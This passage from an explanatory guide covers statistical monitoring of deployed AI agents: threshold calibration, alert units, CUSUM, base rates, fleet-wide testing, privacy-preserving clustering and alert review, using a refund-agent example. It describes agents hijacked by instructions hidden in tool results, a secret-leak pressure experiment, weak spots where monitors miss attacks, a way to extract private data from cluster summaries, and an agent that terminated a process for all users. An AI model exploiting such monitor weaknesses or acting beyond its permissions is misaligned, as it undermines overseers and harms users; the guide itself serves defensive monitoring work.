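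Undetected faults have the opposite effect. If the threshold is the highest of 9,999 scores, a single undetected fraud in the calibration month can set it, and the monitor will then miss every later fraud that scores no higher. A looser target is less fragile. At 1%, the threshold is the 100th-highest score, so one fraud hardly moves it.

New sessions may also differ from the ones used for calibration. Gao tested activation probes that predict whether an agent will carry out an instruction hidden in a tool result. For a budget of 10%, the calibration data indicated with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was at most 8.9%. On the test data, the main probe raised a false alarm in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. Gao calculates that there was less than a 0.2% chance of a result this bad if the two sets of cases came from the same population, so they almost certainly did not. The refund shop could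 have the same problem in December if it calibrates in October.

### Alerts per call and per session

A false-positive rate also needs a unit, such as per call or per session. Suppose a monitor checks every tool call a coding agent makes and has a false-positive rate of 0.1% per call. If a session has 50 calls and the calls are independent, the chance of at least one false alert is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%. For the refund agent, with five calls, the chance is about 0.5%.

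Monitors that score data at fixed intervals have the same problem. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for data that arrive every ten seconds, which the paper equates to roughly one false alarm every three hours.

In practice, the calls in a session are not independent. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) describes an experiment in which one agent held a secret, such as a password for deploying software, and had been told never to share it. A second agent pressed it for the secret for up to 20 rounds. Before each call by the first agent, a probe read that agent's activations and predicted whether the call would leak the secret. Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in harmless control episodes.

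Episodes in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 calls. If each call had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, about 69% of these episodes would have contained at least one flag. Only 59% did, because flags clustered in the same episodes. Clustering helps staff who review whole sessions, since five flags in one session require one review instead of five. But it also means they can't calculate the rate per session from the rate per call.

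The shop can avoid the calculation by calibrating on whole sessions. The monitor records the highest score of any call in each calibration session, then compares the highest score in each new session with these. *SwarmReconGuard* and *PrefixGuard* both describe this method. The false-positive rate then applies to whole sessions, no matter how the calls within them depend on each other. But the new sessions should be about as long as the calibration sessions, because a longer session has more chances of producing a high score.

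Setting the threshold per episode instead of per call reduces recall. With a per-call threshold, Raghav's probe caught 31 of 38 leaks. With a threshold that produced any flags in only about one in 20 harmless episodes, it caught 10. Raghav chose this second threshold using the test episodes, to show the trade-off. Calibrating on training data instead can produce far more false alarms than intended. When the threshold came from the training episodes, the probe flagged 29% of harmless test episodes, nearly six times the target.

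The right unit for the alert rate depends on what happens after an alert. If each alert sends one call to a reviewer, the rate per call determines the reviewer's workload. If an alert stops the agent, the rate per session matters because customers will notice when their sessions are interrupted.

### Alerts that come too late

Counting whole sessions gives a monitor credit even for an alert that comes too late to help. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) counts an alert only if the first flag comes once the agent has committed to something harmful and no later than the action that completes the harmful goal. In one example, an agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it mails the stolen passwords to the attacker. A first flag at message 25 is in time. One at message 71 is too late, and one at message 1 is too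 early because the agent has done nothing wrong yet.

*PrefixGuard* compares its method with three older ones that learn only from successful runs, which makes them baseline monitors in the strict sense. One of them, principal component analysis (PCA), learns how the counts of different actions usually vary together. With a budget of 10% false alarms per run, PCA flagged every failed run on three of the four benchmarks, but on average its alert came when only 4 to 8% of the run remained. An alert that late may still be useful for an agent whose last step is a payment. On the fourth benchmark, where agents browse websites, PCA caught only 41% of failed runs.

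The other two methods, DeepLog and LogBERT, predict which action should occur at each point in a log. They did much worse than PCA, with recall between 8% and 56%. A simple profile of action counts may be a better first choice for a baseline monitor than a neural network that models the order of actions, at least on these benchmarks.

### Small changes that last

Some faults never produce an unusual session. Suppose a model update makes the refund agent overpay slightly, raising the average refund from $40 to $42. The shop could lose up to $20,000 a month, but each refund looks normal, and any threshold low enough to catch a $2 difference would flag a large share of ordinary sessions.

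The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, detects such shifts by adding up small deviations. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial inspection. Each day, the monitor takes the average refund and calculates xₜ, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the normal average. It then updates a running total, which starts at zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

The monitor raises an alert when Sₜ exceeds a limit h. The allowance k is usually half the shift the shop wants to detect. On most normal days xₜ is smaller than k, so the total falls back towards zero. After a lasting shift, xₜ is usually larger than k, so the total climbs.

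Suppose the daily average has a standard deviation of $2, and the shop chooses k = 0.5 and h = 4. The first week after the update might look like this.

| Day | Average refund | xₜ | Sₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40.40 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | $42.80 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | $41.60 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | $43.80 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 5 | $41.20 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 6 | $42.20 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 7 | $43.00 | 1.5 | 4.3 |

No day is even two standard deviations above normal, but the monitor raises an alert on day 7.

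Raising the limit h reduces false alarms but delays detection. The next table compares two limits with a plain threshold on each day's average. The figures assume that days are independent and that daily averages are normally distributed.

| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Alert if one day exceeds 3 standard deviations | 741 days | 44 days |
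| CUSUM, h = 4 | about 340 days | about 8 days |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | about 930 days | about 10 days |

With h = 5, CUSUM raises fewer false alarms than the plain threshold and detects the shift more than a month sooner. This advantage is specific to small shifts. If the average refund jumped to $60 overnight, both methods would raise an alert on the first day. CUSUM is slower to detect shifts smaller than the one the shop designed it for. With h = 5, it would take about 38 days to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, or $1.

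Real refunds vary with weekends, sales and seasons, so days are not independent. The shop would have to remove those patterns first, for instance by comparing each Monday with earlier Mondays. Otherwise, the total could climb every December. A CUSUM alert shows only that something changed, probably soon after the total was last at zero, and doesn't identify a session to read.

### Why rare problems make most alerts false

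Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, and 10 of them are real problems. Its monitor has the same 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate as the refund shop's monitor in the first example. It flags 9 of the 10 problems and about 1,000 of the 99,990 normal sessions, so fewer than 1 in 100 alerts are real. At the refund shop, nearly half the alerts were real because problems made up 1% of sessions.

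The general formula is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the prevalence, R is the recall and F is the false-positive rate. In the example, πR is 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009 and (1 − π)F is about 0.01, so precision is about 0.9%.

When problems are rare, most of a monitor's alerts can be false even if it catches 90% of problems and wrongly flags only 1% of normal sessions. Expecting most alerts to be real on the basis of those two rates is called the base-rate fallacy, because it ignores how rare the problems are. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied the point to computer security and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits a detector's performance. The rate a detector needs may in some cases be too low to achieve.

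In the example, improving recall from 90% to 100% would give the company one more real alert a day, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove 900 false ones. At five minutes per alert, staff would spend about 84 hours a day reviewing the current monitor's alerts.

For half of its alerts to be real, the company could have at most nine false ones a day, a false-positive rate of 0.009%. To calibrate a threshold to that rate, it would need at least 11,110 normal sessions, or about 33,000 for 95% confidence. It collects 33,000 in eight hours, though those hours may not represent the whole week. The refund shop would need more than three months to collect as many.

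### Rare attacks in tests of agent detectors

Published tests rarely reflect this problem, because researchers put many attacks in their test sets. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* examined eleven evaluations of detectors that read agent traces. In the test sets that mixed normal cases with attacks or other anomalies, the anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

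The paper then tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent traces, and calculated their precision at lower attack rates. One detector combined counts of each tool with general features such as session length, and had an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 77% and a false-positive rate of 19%. Another, a recurrent network that used the order of the tools, had an AUROC of 0.936, a recall of 68% and a false-positive rate of 4.5%. The precision formula gives these results.

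| Share of sessions with an attack | Precision, combined detector | Precision, sequence detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test set | 80% | 94% |
| 10% | 31% | 63% |
| 2% | 7.6% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

At an attack rate of 2%, the combined detector raises about 12 false alerts for every real one. The AUROC is the same in every row.

Precision also depended on which normal sessions the test included. The combined detector flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of "hard" ones, which are harmless but easy to confuse with attacks. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision was 0.117 with ordinary sessions only and 0.039 with hard ones only. The 0.076 figure comes from a mixture in which 27% of the normal sessions were hard. The refund shop has many hard normal sessions on the day of the television recall, so precision that day could be far below the monthly average.

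These detectors learned from labelled attacks, so their scores don't show how well a learned baseline would do. But the formula works for any detector with a known recall and false-positive rate. Advani's Trajectory Guard, for example, had a recall of 91% and wrongly flagged about 5% of normal traces. If 1% of sessions were real problems, about 16% of its alerts would be real. Agent-Sentry, by Sequeira and Iqbal, blocked 96.8% of attacks and 3.6% of normal traces, so at the same 1% rate about 21% of its alerts would be real.

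Even with a capable model as the judge, most alerts can be false when attacks are rare. The paper also tested AlignmentCheck, the monitor that compares actions with the user's request. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision on AgentDrift was 7.3% with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and 5.4% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On recorded runs from AgentDojo, its precision was 9.6% with Llama and 32% with Claude, though the error range for the Claude figure is 20% to 59%.

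One detector, a classifier that read the full text of each trace, flagged 76% of the attacks and none of the 825 normal sessions, but it had learned how the synthetic data were written. For instance, the token "2026" occurred in 74% of the ordinary training traces and only 5% of the attacked ones. Near-perfect precision on a benchmark may therefore be a reason to look for such shortcuts before trusting the detector.

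### What strict thresholds do to recall

Raising the alert threshold reduces false alerts but can also lower recall. How much recall remains depends on the few normal sessions with the highest scores, and AUROC gives little information about them.

Suppose 92 of 100 normal sessions score 1, the other eight score 3, and every problem session scores 2. A random problem session outscores a random normal one 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But any threshold low enough to catch the problem sessions also flags the eight normal sessions that score 3, which is a false-positive rate of 8%. If the limit is 5%, the threshold has to be set too high to catch any problem sessions.

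Gao's experiments include a case much like this one. Gao tested probes on four tasks, training them on labelled examples and sometimes combining them with features of the text. Each threshold was fixed on separate calibration data before the test.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Recall, 5% budget | Recall, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
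| Whether a model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| Whether an agent will obey a hidden instruction | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
| Whether an agent will fail a task in a browser | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

In the third row, the monitor caught none of 38 cases at a budget of 5%. This contrasts with its AUROC partly because the AUROC compares single attempts, while each case contains up to ten attempts at the same task, and a false alarm on any of them counts against the budget. Gao's main version of the probe, scored by case, had a lower AUROC of 0.80 and caught two of the 38. The exact figures are uncertain because the test fell just short of Gao's planned minimum of 40 problem cases, but neither version would be much use as an alarm.

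In the fourth row, Gao had only 23 independent normal cases for calibration. The formula requires 29 for a budget of 10% and 59 for 5%, so the monitor set no threshold and raised no alerts. Listing the monitor with zero false positives would be accurate but misleading.

The first two rows are more encouraging. For high-stakes requests, at a budget of 5%, a monitor caught 38% using only the text and 64% using the activations as well. Neither version reached Gao's target of 80% at both budgets.

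Choosing a monitor by AUROC can also mean choosing the wrong one. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a version of the probe specifically for low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A similar version for the 5% budget did worse than the original, so the method isn't reliable yet.

Coarse scores can stop a monitor from raising any alerts. The main monitor in *PrefixGuard* is a neural network trained on runs labelled as successes or failures. At a nominal budget of 10%, it caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Huang and colleagues compared it with 48 automata, simpler models that represent a run as moves between a limited number of states, each with one risk score. At the same budget, 25 of the 48 raised no alert on any test run.

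In those 25, too many successful calibration runs had reached the highest-risk state. A threshold at that state's score would have exceeded the budget, so the threshold had to be above every score the automaton could give. The refund shop would have the same problem if its monitor sorted sessions into "low", "medium" and "high" risk. If 3% of normal sessions were "high", no threshold could keep the false-positive rate to 1% and still catch anything, so the shop would need a finer score.

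Raghav tried to remove false alerts by stopping an agent only if both the probe and a detector that read the text flagged the same call. At the same rate of stopped harmless episodes, the best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking episodes, compared with 10 for the probe alone. The text detectors missed most leaks at such strict thresholds, so requiring their agreement discarded real alerts. Raghav suggests passing alerts to a reviewer who has different information, such as a person or a program that checks the drafted reply before the agent sends it.

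### What an evaluation has to state

Precision can't be interpreted without knowing the prevalence, and neither can F1, which includes precision. Pramod and colleagues leave out F1 because misuse is rare in reality but common in benchmarks, and instead report recall at a fixed budget of false positives. From recall and the false positive rate, a reader can calculate precision for any prevalence. An operator who doesn't know the prevalence can try several plausible values, as *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* does with 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, though even 1% may be too high for many deployments.

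An evaluation should describe the normal sessions used to measure the false-positive rate, preferably with a separate rate for each kind, and it should include enough of them. If a monitor flags none of 300 normal sessions, its true false-positive rate could still be about 1%, which would give a company with 100,000 sessions a day about 1,000 false alerts daily. The evaluation should also state whether it counts calls, sessions or something else, and whether the alerts came in time to act on.

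Finally, the evaluators should set the threshold on separate data before the test. If they try many thresholds on the test data and report the best one, the result shows what the monitor could have done if someone had known the answers. For a baseline monitor, the separate data should also contain only normal examples.

The refund shop's monitor uses a threshold set on March's normal sessions and raises at most one alert per session. A usable result might be that it flagged 0.5% of ordinary sessions in April, 4% of normal sessions during the television recall, and 70 of 100 planted frauds. If 1% of sessions are fraudulent, about 59% of alerts would be real on an ordinary day and 15% during the recall. If only 0.1% are fraudulent, those shares fall to 12% and under 2%.

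## Watching many deployments at once

The refund agent may well come from a software company that runs similar agents for thousands of shops. If the company serves 10,000 shops averaging 100 sessions a day each, it has a million sessions to check every day, and some of the shops will be new, with hardly any history. But the company can compare shops with each other, which no single shop can do.

### The cost of checking every session

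Advani timed several detectors on single traces. Multiplying those times by a million gives the company's daily load.

| Detector | Time per trace | Time for a million traces |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | under 1 ms | under 17 minutes |
| Trajectory Guard | 32 ms | 9 hours |
| Trajectory Guard without a GPU | 161 ms | 45 hours |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 as judge | 603 ms | 168 hours |

Seven copies of the judge running round the clock could handle its 168 hours of work a day, a figure that may include network delays. The fee is the bigger obstacle. At 3,000 tokens a session, as for the cracked kettle, the judge has to read 3 billion tokens a day. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, this would cost about $1.1 million a year. A coding agent's sessions can be many times longer. Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that organisations may avoid monitoring because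 of its cost, and that lengthy agent tasks strain resources most.

The usual remedy is to run a light check on everything and a thorough check on a small part of it. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, in private preview as of September 2026, does this for agents on Google's platform. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. Statistical methods and small machine-learning models scan all the traffic for outliers. A language model then reads the flagged sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation. The last layer inspects individual tool calls, including the history of their parameters. Snowflake's *Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories* analyzes agent traces in two stages.

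Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes a user who asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly, starting further down the catalogue each time, until it has retrieved everything. No call causes an error or breaks an explicit rule. The statistical layer flags the session because of the number of calls and their repetition. The language model identifies the exchange as systematic scraping and reports "resource exhaustion" with critical severity and a probability of 95%. It also recommends measures such as limiting that user's access to the tool.

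An employee doing the annual stocktake would leave much the same trace. Google's documentation gives no recall or false-alarm rate for any layer, so a customer can't tell from it how often a 95% verdict is right. Google is working on a way for customers to define anomalies for their own business and test those definitions on past traffic, which might help with cases like the stocktake.

All of this analysis happens after the agent has acted. When Google unveiled the feature in April 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* described it as working in real time. Google's documentation now describes it as "near real-time", and the analysis runs separately from the agent to avoid slowing it down. A customer's software can retrieve the findings and block later tool calls. That could interrupt the copying of a catalogue, but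 it would come too late to prevent a single $900 refund.

If the company scanned every session with Trajectory Guard and passed 5% of them to the judge, the judge would take 8.4 hours to review those 50,000 traces. Both steps together would take about 17 hours, compared with 168 for the judge alone, and the judge's fee would fall by 95%.

Using an initial scan to save judging time loses some recall, because the judge never reads the sessions that the scan clears. Trajectory Guard detected 86% of the RAS-Eval attacks, so even a perfect judge behind it would leave the total at 86%. Gemini detected 91% of the same attacks. In sequence, the two would detect between 77% and 86%, depending on how many attacks both missed. The initial scan should therefore have a low threshold for flagging sessions, since the judge can discard false alerts but can't recover missed attacks. Sending the judge 10%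 of sessions instead of 5% would add another 8.4 hours of judging.

To estimate how many problems the scan misses, the company can also send the judge a random sample of the sessions that the scan passed. But small samples reveal little about rare problems, and the judge misses some problems too. If the judge finds nothing in 1,000 such sessions, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or nearly 3,000 missed problems a day.

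### New deployments with little history

A shop that opened last week may have only ten sessions, too few to show what is normal there. The company can start from a peer group, a set of similar deployments whose pooled behaviour serves as a baseline for each member.

Partial pooling moves gradually from the peers' behaviour to the shop's own:

baseline = (n × own average + k × peer average) / (n + k)

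Here n is the number of sessions the shop has had, and k is the pooling weight. With a peer average of 5 tool calls and k set to 40, a shop whose first ten sessions average 8 calls has a baseline of (80 + 200) / 50 = 5.6 calls. The peer average counts for as much as 40 of the shop's own sessions. If the shop keeps averaging 8 calls, its baseline rises as follows.

| Sessions so far | Baseline |
|---|---|
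| 0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 5.6 |
| 40 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 7.1 |
| 400 | 7.7 |

The company can calculate k from its existing shops. Let σ² be the variance between sessions in the same shop and τ² the variance between the long-run averages of different shops. As estimates of a shop's true average, the average of n of its sessions has an error variance of σ²/n and the peer average has an error variance of τ². Each estimate's weight is the inverse of its error variance, so the weights are n/σ² and 1/τ². Multiplying both by σ² gives n and σ²/τ², so k = σ²/τ². If σ² is 9 and τ² is 0.225, k is 40. The more alike the shops are, the larger k is and the longer a new shop's baseline depends on its peers.

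Peers can mislead when a shop differs from the rest of its group. Among ordinary shops in this group, ten-session averages would vary around 5 with a standard deviation of √(0.9 + 0.225), or about 1.06. This shop's average of 8 is 2.8 standard deviations away, and only about one ordinary shop in 200 would be that far from 5. The shop may sell wine and have to check each customer's age, in which case a baseline of 5.6 makes its normal sessions look too long. The company should check for a misfit like this before it pools, and form the groups from facts such as the agent's tools and role.

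A peer average may also match none of the peers. If half the shops use three calls and the other half use seven, the average is five, and the company should split the group. A fault that the peers share is worse. If a faulty update makes every established agent skip the policy check, the one new agent that still checks the policy will look abnormal.

Shared thresholds can also hide differences between shops. A false-positive rate of 1% across the fleet could mean 0.1% at 9,000 shops and 9.1% at the other 1,000, where staff would soon stop reading the alerts. The Exabeam executive recommends a separate baseline for every agent, which would avoid this problem, but only once each agent has a history.

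### Ten thousand tests a day

Suppose the company tests each shop once a day and raises an alert when the p-value is at most 0.001. Even if all 10,000 agents are behaving normally, the company should expect 10 false alerts a day. An alert from a single hijacked agent would then be one of about eleven that day.

The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a remedy in 1995. Their procedure controls the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false alerts among all alerts. The company chooses a rate q, such as 10%, and sorts its m p-values from smallest to largest. It then finds the last rank i at which the p-value is at most i × q/m, and flags that shop and every shop ranked before it.

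With ten shops and a q of 10%, the top of the list might look like this.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.04 | No | No |
| 5 | 0.210 | 0.05 | No | No |

If the remaining p-values are all above 0.3, rank 3 is the last within its limit, so the procedure flags the shops at ranks 1 to 3. The shop at rank 2 gets an alert even though its p-value is over the limit for that rank, because ten normal shops would produce an average of 0.3 p-values below 0.03, and 0.3 is 10% of three alerts.

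With 10,000 shops, the limit at rank 1 is 0.1/10,000 = 0.00001. If only one shop deviates, its p-value generally has to be that small. On a normal distribution, the shop has to be 4.3 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.1 for a p-value of 0.001. Under the conformal rule, where the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), the company needs at least 99,999 calibration sessions, which the original refund shop would take ten months to collect.

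That figure applies if each test scores one session. If each test scores a shop's whole day, the calibration set has to consist of whole days, and one shop would take 274 years to produce enough of them. The 10,000 shops together would take ten days, provided they are similar enough to share a calibration set.

The procedure is much better suited to widespread problems. When 50 shops deviate together, the limit at rank 50 is 0.0005, so 1,999 calibration sessions are enough.

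A procedure with a false-discovery rate of 10% can also produce mostly false alerts over a year. On a day when every agent is normal, any alert is false, and the procedure can raise one on up to 10% of such days. Suppose one shop has a real problem on one day in 100, and every agent is normal on the other days. Over 1,000 days, the company could have about 99 days with false alerts and at most 10 with a real alert. This is the base-rate problem again, although the fixed threshold of 0.001 would have produced about 10,000 false alerts in the same period.

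Another option is to keep the threshold at 0.001 but alert staff only if the same shop exceeds it two days running. If the days are independent, 10,000 normal shops would cause one false alert every 100 days. This rule delays detection by a day and misses an attack that lasts only an afternoon. A week-long sale would still cause a false alert, because the shop would look unusual every day.

Staff who can read only a fixed number of alerts could rank them. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested this on clusters of computer-security alerts. An isolation forest stayed within the paper's strict error limit for queues of up to about 55 clusters, an autoencoder up to about 85, and a method based on reinforcement learning up to 299. The best detector may depend on how many alerts staff can read. However, the isolation forest's precision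 was still 96% with all 503 clusters in the queue, so nearly all of the clusters were malicious. Ranking is much harder in a fleet of mostly normal agents.

### One cause, many alerts

If monitors at 500 shops raise alerts on the same morning, all the alerts may reflect genuine deviations with a single cause, such as an overnight update to the language model. Staff who investigate the alerts one by one would then find the same explanation each time. The infrastructure bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 could have looked like this to a company with thousands of agents running on that model.

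In this invented example, the company can group the alerts by what the shops have in common, such as a new model or a new payment tool, then compare alert rates between groups.

| Model | Payment tool | Shops | Alerts | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | New | 2,000 | 460 | 23% |
| New | Old | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Old | New | 500 | 115 | 23% |
| Old | Old | 7,000 | 14 | 0.2% |

The full table suggests that the new payment tool is causing the alerts and that the model makes no difference. Grouping only by model gives an alert rate of 18% for the new version and 1.7% for the old one, because most shops with the new model also have the new tool.

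This comparison requires every log to record the model and tool versions. Rao and colleagues describe fragmented logging across distributed systems as a barrier to monitoring. They also cite research showing that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of all agents at one instant. The company may therefore struggle to tell which alerts began first.

Grouping can also hide an attack if somebody hijacked one of the 460 agents that same morning. To find the hijacked agent, the company can subtract the group's shared change from each shop's change. If the new tool adds two calls to a typical session, a shop whose sessions grew by six calls still stands out by four. The group also needs its own alert, because the subtraction would otherwise hide a fault in the tool that affects every shop.

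A change shared by many deployments can be too small to stand out in any one of them. If an update raises the daily score of 2,500 shops by half a standard deviation, few of them will cross an alert threshold. But if the scores are independent, their average has a standard deviation 1/√2,500, or 0.02, times that of a single shop, so the update moves the average by 25 of its standard deviations. Real shops' scores are not independent, because the shops share weekends and holidays, and this makes their average vary more. A company that introduces updates gradually can allow for this by comparing updated shops with those still waiting, since both groups have the same weekends and holidays.

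Finding a fault that was present from the start requires a different approach. InfoQ's *Google Open Sources Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA)* (2026) describes a tool that looks for failures recurring across an agent's sessions and traces them to the source code in use. In a replay of 32 sessions, developers' changes to the agent's prompts reduced the number that bypassed seat selection from 15 to two, and the number that omitted a dietary preference from seven to none. Thirty-two sessions are too few to judge the tool, but a baseline learned from the original sessions would have treated the seat-selection fault as normal because it occurred in nearly half of them.

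### Patterns across many conversations

Grouping alerts doesn't help if no session has raised one. If 900 people each send a different shop the same invented story about an empty parcel, each shop gets one ordinary complaint and pays one refund. Someone would have to compare conversations across shops to see the pattern.

Anthropic built an early system for this kind of comparison, Clio, which looks for patterns in how people use its Claude models. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), by Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, describes its four stages, each of which uses a language model. An extractor reduces each conversation to short descriptions, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out identifying details. An embedder computes embeddings of these descriptions so that the system can cluster similar ones. The system discards clusters with few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations,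 and a summariser describes each remaining cluster. Finally, an auditor grades each summary for privacy on a scale from 1 (contains names or locations) to 5 (contains only general details).

For the company, one cluster might be "customers who report an empty parcel". The baseline is the usual size of each cluster, not the clusters alone. If this cluster normally has 200 conversations a day and suddenly has 900, staff have a reason to investigate, even if no shop has noticed anything.

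Commercial tools now offer similar clustering for agents. Amazon's AgentCore clusters users' requests and summaries of what the agent did, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Detecting silent agent failures with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore optimization*. The article gives the example of an operator who discovers that only 40% of traffic is a use the agent was designed for and 30% is a use nobody anticipated. That operator would also learn that the agent's baseline has to cover several different jobs.

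Finding a cluster doesn't establish what caused it. The 900 empty parcels could be an organised fraud or the work of one dishonest courier. Rao and colleagues note that Clio can't definitively determine what users intended, and that its findings may not carry over to other AI systems with different users.

### Privacy and detail

Clio's minimum cluster size protects people whose conversations are unusual. It would also remove the thirty refunds of $45 to one bank card, because the minimum is 50. A lower minimum might reveal the fraud, but it could also expose a customer who mentioned an illness while asking for a refund. Clio's developers describe this as a trade-off between privacy and granularity.

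Even a minimum of 50 conversations per cluster doesn't fully protect customers. *CLIOPATRA* presents a way to extract private information from cluster summaries. One possible weakness is that the minimum protects a customer only if the other 49 conversations came from other people. An attacker could write 49 similar conversations to get the customer's cluster over the limit. If the system counts users instead, the attacker needs 49 accounts. *CanaryBench* (2026) is a stress test for leaks from these summaries.

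*Urania* (2025) replaces these rules of thumb with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what the system publishes. In its simplest form, the condition is

P(output from D) ≤ e^ε × P(output from D′)

The condition must hold for every possible output and for any two sets of conversations, D and D′, that differ by one conversation. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one conversation changes the probability of any output by at most about 11%. Anyone who reads the output therefore learns very little about whether a particular conversation was in the data.

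For a simple count, the system can meet this condition by adding random noise. With the standard method and ε = 0.1, the published count is within 30 of the true count 95% of the time. A cluster of 3,000 conversations would appear as roughly 2,970 to 3,030, which is accurate enough for most purposes, but a cluster of 30 could appear as anything from 0 to 60.

The noise has to be larger still if the guarantee covers everything one person did. To protect a customer with up to thirty sessions, the system needs thirty times as much noise. Because the method is designed to hide what any one person did, it would also hide thirty fraudulent refunds by one customer.

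Summaries take more steps to produce than counts. *Urania* first generates about 4,000 differentially private summaries, then clusters them into roughly 70 themes. Google's Gemini model suggests names for the themes and merges duplicates. The system then assigns each summary to the nearest theme and renames the themes to fit their contents. These later steps use only summaries that are already private, so they don't weaken the privacy guarantee. *CALLIOPE*, published in October 2026, has the same goal but doesn't use embeddings.

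How much detail to give up depends on who will read the results. Rao and colleagues distinguish tools that publish aggregated findings from tools that stay inside an organisation, where other safeguards can protect the data. They also warn that the times and details of an agent's activity can help identify a user even when the records contain no name. The company could publish privacy-preserving summaries of what customers ask for and keep payment records in a restricted system. Counting refunds per card in that system would catch all thirty.

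## Investigating an alert and responding to it

The refund shop's monitor raised an alert on the $900 refund that skipped the policy check. The reviewer can't tell from the conformal p-value of 0.005 whether a customer hijacked the agent or the shop recalled a television that morning.

### What the reviewer needs

An alert should at least show which parts of the trace raised the score. This is easy with a transition model, which can rank the steps by how unlikely each one was and put, for example, an unusual jump from lookup to refund at the top. An autoencoder's error is harder to interpret because it can come from the whole trace.

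The reviewer then needs the request, the permissions the agent used, its actions and the outcome.

| Evidence | Television recall | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer returns a recalled model | The message contains instructions to the agent |
| Permissions | A manager suspended the policy check | Nobody changed the agent's instructions |
| Actions | The agent looks up the order and refunds its price | The agent refunds more than the order's price |
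| Outcome | $900 goes back to the card that paid | $900 goes to a new card, or the bank blocks it |

Permissions are often the hardest thing to establish. The trace shows that the agent was able to pay without opening the policy, but not whether anyone had allowed it to. That permission may be in a manager's email. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) recommends keeping a time-stamped record of every change to a system, including model updates, tool access and approvals. With such a record, the reviewer could quickly check for the permission and close the television case.

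What the shop has to do next depends on whether the payment went through. Even a blocked payment can confirm an attack, but the shop has money to recover only if the payment was completed.

### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

The data company Snowflake reports that reviewers examined 610 internal sessions flagged by its own detector. They checked the original requests, the agents' actions, evidence of authorisation and the outcomes. The detector looks for dangerous activity, mainly cyber misuse, and does not measure departures from a learned baseline.

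| Verdict | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if all 28 unsettled sessions were real problems, only 8% of the flagged sessions would be real. When problems are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. Another cause here was that most of the authorised sessions involved the same kinds of steps as an attack. They included defensive security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks, analysis of system logs and code optimisation. An engineer checking which accounts can read a database may run the same commands as an intruder looking for a way in. Snowflake concluded that "mechanism and model confidence were poor substitutes for context".

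Snowflake doesn't present these figures as accuracy in production. The detector selected the sessions, the reviewers applied a conservative standard, and 26 cases remained open. The review also left out sessions the detector had not flagged, so it gives no estimate of recall.

Another Snowflake post describes separate trials of the detector that suggest how much context can help. One covered about 6,000 sessions by staff whose job is to attack the company's own systems. The detector first linked every one of them to risky activity, but issued no alerts once it took into account what their tests allowed. In a second trial, with about 12,000 traces from ordinary engineers, it flagged three people. In the one real case, an agent had terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two people were developing software in a way that resembled scanning a network.

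The refund shop could similarly give its monitor a list of recalled products. The list has to come from the shop, because a hijacker could write "this television is on the recall list" in a message. Authorisation can also hide misuse by authorised people, such as an employee refunding a friend's television during the recall.

### Choosing a response

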